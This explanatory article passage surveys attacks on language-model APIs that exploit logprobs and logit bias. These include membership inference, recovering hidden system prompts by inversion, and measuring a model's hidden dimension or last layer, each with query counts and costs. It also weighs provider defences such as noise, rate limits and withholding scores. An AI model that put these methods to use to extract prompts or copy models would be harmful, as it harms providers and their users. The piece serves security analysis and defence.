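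One reason is that language models are typically trained on each passage only about once, so they have little chance to overfit to it. In models trained on repeated data, the attacks improved steadily with the number of repetitions. Another reason is that "non-member" text, which is outside the training set, often overlaps with text in it. In the average non-member Wikipedia passage, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. Overlap is not a complete explanation, since GitHub code had the most overlap and was still the easiest to attack.

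Earlier studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8, but they had used older texts as members and newer ones as non-members, so a test could succeed by detecting a passage's age. Duan and colleagues also changed a few tokens in training passages, and the tests confidently classified the altered passages as non-members. An exact membership test can therefore miss leaks that matter, because a near-copy of a private message can be as sensitive as the original.

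That left open whether the tests were weak or the models leaked little about their training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA at a much larger scale. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 of them as shadow models for each attack. With one pass through a normal amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Training a 44-million-parameter model with two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

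The simple tests therefore miss some signal, but even a much stronger attack finds only a modest amount under normal training. That attack also requires training 128 models equivalent to the target, which rules it out against a leading commercial model. An attacker might still make confident guesses about a few passages, because AUC is also an average. Hayes and colleagues found that examples from late in training tended to be more exposed. They found no correlation between how easily an attacker can detect a passage and how easily the model can be made to reproduce it, so a model may have memorised text even if a membership attack does poorly.

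*Pop Quiz Attack* (2026), a paper on attacks without access to a model's internals, still describes membership signals as difficult to isolate. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points to the same problems of scale and near-duplicate text. The risk is probably greater when an organisation fine-tunes a language model on a small private dataset, because training may repeat the data ten times or more. Duan and colleagues note that many of the successful attacks on language models came from such settings.

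### Rebuilding a hidden prompt

Membership inference can only test whether a text the attacker already has was in the training data, whereas prompt reconstruction, or "inversion", tries to recover text the attacker has not seen. A company that builds a chatbot usually puts its own secret instructions before the user's message. An attacker who cannot get the model to output them can try to work them out from the next-token probabilities.

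Hidden prompts can be inferred from next-token probabilities because every earlier token slightly affects them. *Language Model Inversion* showed this by replacing one word near the start of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym. Much later in the passage, the probabilities of the most likely next tokens had barely changed, but small differences remained among the thousands of unlikely ones.

Morris and colleagues trained a small language model to reconstruct prompts from these traces. They ran about 2.3 million prompts through Llama 2 7B, an open model, and trained the small model on the 32,000 next-token probabilities that followed each one. It recovered 27 per cent of unseen prompts exactly, and 23 per cent on the chat version of Llama 2. Many of its failures were close. For example, it reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck and *Of Mice and Men* as one about J.D. Salinger and *The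 Catcher in the Rye*. The method needs almost the entire list of probabilities, so a few top logprobs are not enough unless the attacker can rebuild the rest with logit bias. A similar model trained only on Llama's text replies recovered no prompts exactly.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this with the shortcut from the previous section: slightly more logprobs than the hidden dimension contain everything in the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they put this at about 4,600 values instead of 100,277. The saving let them use the probabilities at many steps of a reply instead of only the first, which helps because some parts of a prompt affect the answer only later. These are the exact recovery rates for Llama 2 Chat:

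| Method | What the attacker sees | General instructions | Code prompts | Conversation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier text-based method | Text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| *Language Model Inversion* | Full probabilities at one step | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Compressed logprobs at 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The first row shows that text reveals more than the failed experiment of 2023 suggested. The inversion models trained only on prompts like those in the "general instructions" column, so the other two columns better indicate how the method handles unfamiliar prompts. Results in those columns vary widely. Newer models may also be harder to invert. On Llama 3 Instruct, a 32-step version of the method recovered 32.6 per cent of general instructions.

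Nazir and colleagues assume that the attacker can get the logprobs of the same few thousand tokens at every step. An API with logit bias and the top logprob makes this possible, but reconstructing one prompt from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo over 64 steps would require about 294,000 values, and each value can take several queries. Training the inversion model is a bigger obstacle because it requires such values for some two million prompts. Collecting them is feasible on an open model that the attacker runs, but hardly through a paid API. Nazir and colleagues propose a way to reuse an inversion model on another target, which would avoid collecting the values again. In the 2023 experiments, simply moving an inversion model from the 7-billion to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat cut its token-level accuracy score from 76 to 44 out of 100.

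*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes an attacker who sees only text from the service but has a copy of the model's weights. This assumption is realistic for developers such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which publish their weights and also run public services.

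## What providers can restrict, and what each restriction costs

Proofpoint could let customers drop its score header because few of them needed it. Many other providers offer scores as a feature, so customers also lose any score information withheld from attackers.

### Withholding or coarsening the numbers

The strictest restriction is to return only the label or the text. This stops attacks that solve equations from exact probabilities, but label-only attacks still work with more queries. It also prevents users from basing decisions on confidence scores. For example, a clinic could no longer send every result below 90 per cent confidence to a doctor.

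Customers of a language model can recover some of the withheld information by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.9, the share of "yes" in 100 replies will typically be within about 0.03 of it. *Create chat completion*, a reference page for OpenAI's API, lists a maximum of 128 replies per request, but the customer pays for every one.

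An attacker can also estimate token probabilities by counting how often each token appears in replies, but this works only for likely tokens. A token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million replies, and recovering the last layer or a hidden prompt usually requires information about thousands of unlikely tokens. Raising the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax, makes rare tokens more frequent. In the example "The parcel will arrive", a temperature of 2 raises the probability of "soon" from 0.042 to 0.14. Carlini and colleagues warn that unrestricted temperature settings could leak logits even from an API without logit bias.

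A cap on k does little to protect the full list of token probabilities if users can add a logit bias in the same request, because an attacker can still recover the list with more requests. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, raising k from 5 to 20, OpenAI's current maximum, would cut the number of requests needed from 25,000 to about 5,300. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full list from an API that caps k and doesn't allow logit bias. Most customers only want the leading candidates, but the cap does affect someone comparing "yes" with "no" when "no" falls outside the top k.

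Rounding confidence scores protects a model less than it might seem to. The logistic regression model that returned 0.731 and 0.953 would return 0.73 and 0.95 at two decimal places. Solving the same equations then gives a bias of 0.99 and a weight of 1.95, instead of 1 and 2, and queries at other inputs would reduce the error further. Rounding to two decimal places also hurts customers who need very reliable answers, because 0.991 and 0.999 become 0.99 and 1.00, which hides that the first implies nine times as many mistakes as the second. Storing the model's weights in fewer bits doesn't help either. Carlini and colleagues cut Llama 7B from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, and measured the same width with the same number of queries each time.

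### Restricting logit bias

If a provider removes logprobs but keeps logit bias, an attacker needs more queries to rebuild the logits but can still do it, because each reply shows which token scored highest.

Carlini and colleagues calculated the minimum number of queries an attack needs to recover each logit. If a user can bias 300 tokens, each reply picks out one of about 300 candidates, which reveals about 8 bits. Fixing a logit to 18 binary places within a range of 100 takes about 25 bits, so an attack needs at least three queries per logit. Their best attack needed 3.7. The calculation assumes that logits are spread evenly across the range, but real logits cluster, so an attack that exploits this might need fewer than three.

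Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the last layer of a model like GPT-3.5 would cost about $16,000 without logprobs and $500 with them. They thought OpenAI was relying on that expense for protection. But someone only has to pay it once per model, and can then publish the map for others to use.

OpenAI had already stopped accepting its "echo" option together with logprobs in 2023, though it still allowed each alone. Echo repeated the prompt in the reply, and adding logprobs gave a score for every token of the prompt. That would have let an attacker score a whole passage for a membership test in one query.

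In early 2024, Google and OpenAI limited API requests that combine logit bias with logprobs. Carlini and colleagues had built a working version of their attack in November 2023 and notified the vulnerable providers in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024. The limits made the attack roughly ten times as expensive. Measuring the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would then cost about $8,000 instead of $800, which is still little for a competitor. The limits also affect legitimate developers who use logit bias to restrict the answer to "yes" or "no" and want to know how likely each one was.

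Removing logit bias altogether blocks the attack. Anthropic had never offered it, so the attack did not work on its models. But developers use logit bias to ban words, force a reply into a fixed format, and imitate the effect of fine-tuning. OpenAI's "Structured Outputs" option, which makes a reply fit a format the developer supplies, replaces only some of these uses.

Carlini and colleagues suggest a block-list as a compromise, which would let users ban tokens but not otherwise adjust their logits. They write that this would still prevent their attack, but that depends on whether the API returns logprobs that reflect the ban. In the parcel example, banning "soon" raises the probability of "tomorrow" from 0.844 to 0.881. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.958, so "soon" had the remaining 0.042. To prevent this leak, a provider would have to withhold logprobs from requests that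 use a block-list, or report the logprobs from before the ban.

### Limiting and watching queries

The attacks on GPT-3.5's width took up to 40 million queries, so a rate limit is an obvious response. Measuring a width of 4,096 takes slightly more than 4,096 logits per prompt. If each reply reveals five logits, a provider could cap biased queries at about 800 for any one prompt. Carlini and colleagues object that a cap chosen to fit the model would itself be a clue to the width. They also note that the provider would have to pool records from all its users, because an attacker can open many accounts, and that pooling them creates a privacy risk.

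A general limit on requests with logprobs is easier to run but can make logprobs useless to customers. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reported reaching the daily maximum for such requests after three calls. Even a limit that strict would not stop the attack that reveals a model's number format in one call, or a basic membership test, which needs one query per record.

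Providers can also look for suspicious query patterns, such as thousands of random prompts with large logit biases, though Carlini and colleagues caution that attackers can often defeat existing detectors. A detector may also flag outside auditors, because they send much the same queries as someone trying to steal the model. OpenAI asks developers to send a stable identifier for each end user, which helps it trace abuse to a person.

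### Changing the last layer

The width attack relies on the last layer being a plain matrix multiplication. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting that layer in two, with a nonlinear step between the halves. The vector between them would have to be longer than the vocabulary, so for 32,000 tokens the second half alone would have more than a billion entries, compared with 131 million in LLaMA 7B's whole projection matrix. Finlayson and colleagues point to existing designs that avoid the problem, including models that output single bytes and so choose among only about 256 options. The provider has to train a new model for either defense.

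Disguising the width is much easier. The provider adds extra columns to the finished model's projection matrix and feeds them small random numbers. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small's width appear to be 1,024 instead of the documented 768. Customers would hardly notice the change. An attacker still recovers the real directions along with the fake ones. If the random numbers change with each reply, the attacker can remove the fake directions by averaging replies to the same query.

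### Adding noise

An attacker can reduce random noise added to the scores by sending the same prompt repeatedly and averaging the results. Averaging k answers with independent noise divides the noise's standard deviation by the square root of k, so a standard deviation of 1 falls to 0.1 after 100 repeats. To prevent this, the provider has to add the same noise every time it receives the same prompt.

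Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, tested ways of doing this on Mistral-7B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 4,096. They combine the model's last internal vector with a secret key to generate the noise, so each prompt gets its own fixed noise that outsiders can't predict. The watermarking method that inspired this approach generates noise from the last few tokens, which would fail here because an attacker could end every prompt with the same words, get the same noise each time and subtract it. Using one noise list for all prompts fails for the same reason.

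Multiplying the logits by random factors of up to 11 also failed, even though it badly damaged the model's output. In another attempt, the team tried to protect quality by keeping the tokens in their original order. They drew random numbers, sorted them to match the order of the true logits, and planned to add them to the logits. But the sorted numbers alone showed a drop at the true hidden dimension. A complete ranking of the tokens can therefore reveal a model's width even if the API returns no scores.

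Unsorted noise worked if it was large enough. When the team added 0.1 to a random half of the logits, the drop stayed at 4,096. Adding 0.5 left a visible bend, and adding 1 or 2 hid it. Adding 2 lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by 8.5 percentage points.

The paper's preferred method, softplus-then-perturb, loses less. It multiplies all the logits for a prompt by a random number between 1 and 4, applies the softplus function, ln(1 + e^x), and then adds noise. Softplus hardly changes large positive numbers and squeezes negative ones towards zero. If the random number is 2, logits of 5, 3 and 2 become about 10, 6 and 4. These wider gaps make the noise less likely to reorder the best candidates.

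Softplus gives no protection by itself because an attacker can reverse it. Adding 1 to some of the results was also not enough, because an adapted attack still estimated the width at around 3,600. A second attack defeated subtracting 1 by using the most negative value to calculate the size of the shift. Gaussian (normally distributed) noise withstood every attack the team tried, including averaging and a technique for separating a simple pattern from a few large errors.

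| Change to the logits | MMLU score | Distortion of probabilities (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 0 |
| Add 1 to a quarter of tokens | 54.6% | 0.09 |
| Add 3 to a tenth of tokens | 44.8% | 0.59 |
| Gaussian noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.3% | 0.12 |
| Softplus, then the same Gaussian noise | 56.6% | 3.27 |

The last column, KL divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the originals. Softplus-then-perturb preserves the model's answers best and distorts its probabilities by far the most. In the parcel example, a multiplier of 2 alone raises the probability of "tomorrow" from 0.844 to 0.98. The multiplier changes with each prompt, so customers can't correct for it. A provider that uses this method can still offer logprobs, but they are no longer useful to customers who want to know how confident the model is. Plain Gaussian noise would be better for those customers,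 but it would make the answers slightly worse.

There is still little evidence that either method is secure. The designers ran all the attacks themselves, on two small models, and the standard test used 10,000 prompts. In a simulation, averaging began to defeat fresh noise at about 40 repeats. Noise fixed by prompt still worked at 50, but Boyle and colleagues tried no more than that and don't know whether it fails at a higher number.

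### What OpenAI and Google return now

The two companies mostly withhold their newer models' logprobs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprobs options, along with temperature, from any request where the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never return logprobs.

| Model | Logprobs | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | 22 October 2026 |
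| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off | 22 October 2026 |
| Other OpenAI models that support the option | Up to 20 per token | 4 October 2026 |
| Gemini 3 series | None | 26 August 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Available, according to a user | 26 August 2026 |

OpenAI's API reference also still lists a logit bias from −100 to 100, for models that accept it.

Google's change surprised developers. A user whose program relied on the scores for classification reported in a spring 2026 forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests that used to work now returned an error. J_Kvt later asked on the same forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug. The reply was that the models were working as intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

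Neither OpenAI's guide nor the forum reply gives a reason, so security may not be the main one. Logprobs are also less informative for a model that reasons before answering. Its reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time it writes "yes", so the probability of "yes" may be close to 1 even if the reasoning could easily have led to "no".

### The case for exposing scores

Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* shows developers how to use logprobs when a model classifies a sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Developers can use the scores to check the model's calibration, meaning whether answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. They can then set a confidence threshold below which a person takes over. Google Cloud also documents an average logprob per token for comparing candidate answers of different lengths.

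Finlayson and colleagues add another use for logits, which is detecting changes the provider makes to the model. In the toy model with five logits, the first two determine the other three, and those fixed relations identify the last layer. Suppose a prompt used to give (2, 3, 5, 7, −1) and now gives (3, 3, 6, 9, 0). The new list fits the same relations, so the last layer is the same and something before it has changed, perhaps a hidden prompt. If the prompt gives (2, 3, 5, 8, −1) instead, the fourth number is no longer twice the first plus the second, so the provider must have altered the last layer.

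The same check can reveal which model is behind an API. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model and compared it with many candidates. The output matched only the checkpoint that produced it, not even the ones just before and after. An auditor could use this to catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A mismatch is weaker evidence, because slight fine-tuning would hide the model's origin.

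They therefore call the leak a feature, since customers have more reason to trust a provider whose updates they can detect. They also argue that it does providers little harm, because knowing the hidden dimension doesn't help a competitor build a better model, and copying models and reconstructing prompts were already known threats that their method only made cheaper. The argument about prompts looks weaker now that Nazir and colleagues have used the same shortcut to recover far more prompts exactly.

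The audit also needs more than h logits, which an outsider can collect only by using logit bias. The 2024 restrictions therefore made both auditing and model theft more expensive, and auditing is even harder when a model returns no logprobs. A provider could give full scores to selected auditors, but its customers would then have to trust those auditors' findings.

### Copying from text alone

None of these restrictions prevents distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. With full scores, the new model learns from a single example that "tomorrow" had a probability of 0.844, "today" 0.114 and "soon" 0.042. If the API returns only text, each example shows just the word that was chosen. Over many examples the words appear in roughly those proportions, so the new model can learn the same probabilities from text, but it needs more examples. The proof that learning from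 text can be infeasible concerns worst cases and close copies, and a competitor may be satisfied with a model that is good at the same tasks.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues wrote that distilling a model was generally no cheaper than training one. The industry has since taken the threat of distillation seriously. Boyle and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Microsoft was investigating whether a group linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek had improperly obtained OpenAI data. The investigation doesn't establish that copying took place. Distillation clearly has commercial value, though, since OpenAI offers its own customers a distillation product that uses stored replies.

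A provider can make distillation harder only by limiting who gets text, how much they get, or what it contains. OpenAI limits what the text contains for its reasoning models. Its API can return their reasoning in encrypted form, which a customer can send back with the next request but can't read. Anyone training a copy on the replies then has the answers without the full reasoning behind them.
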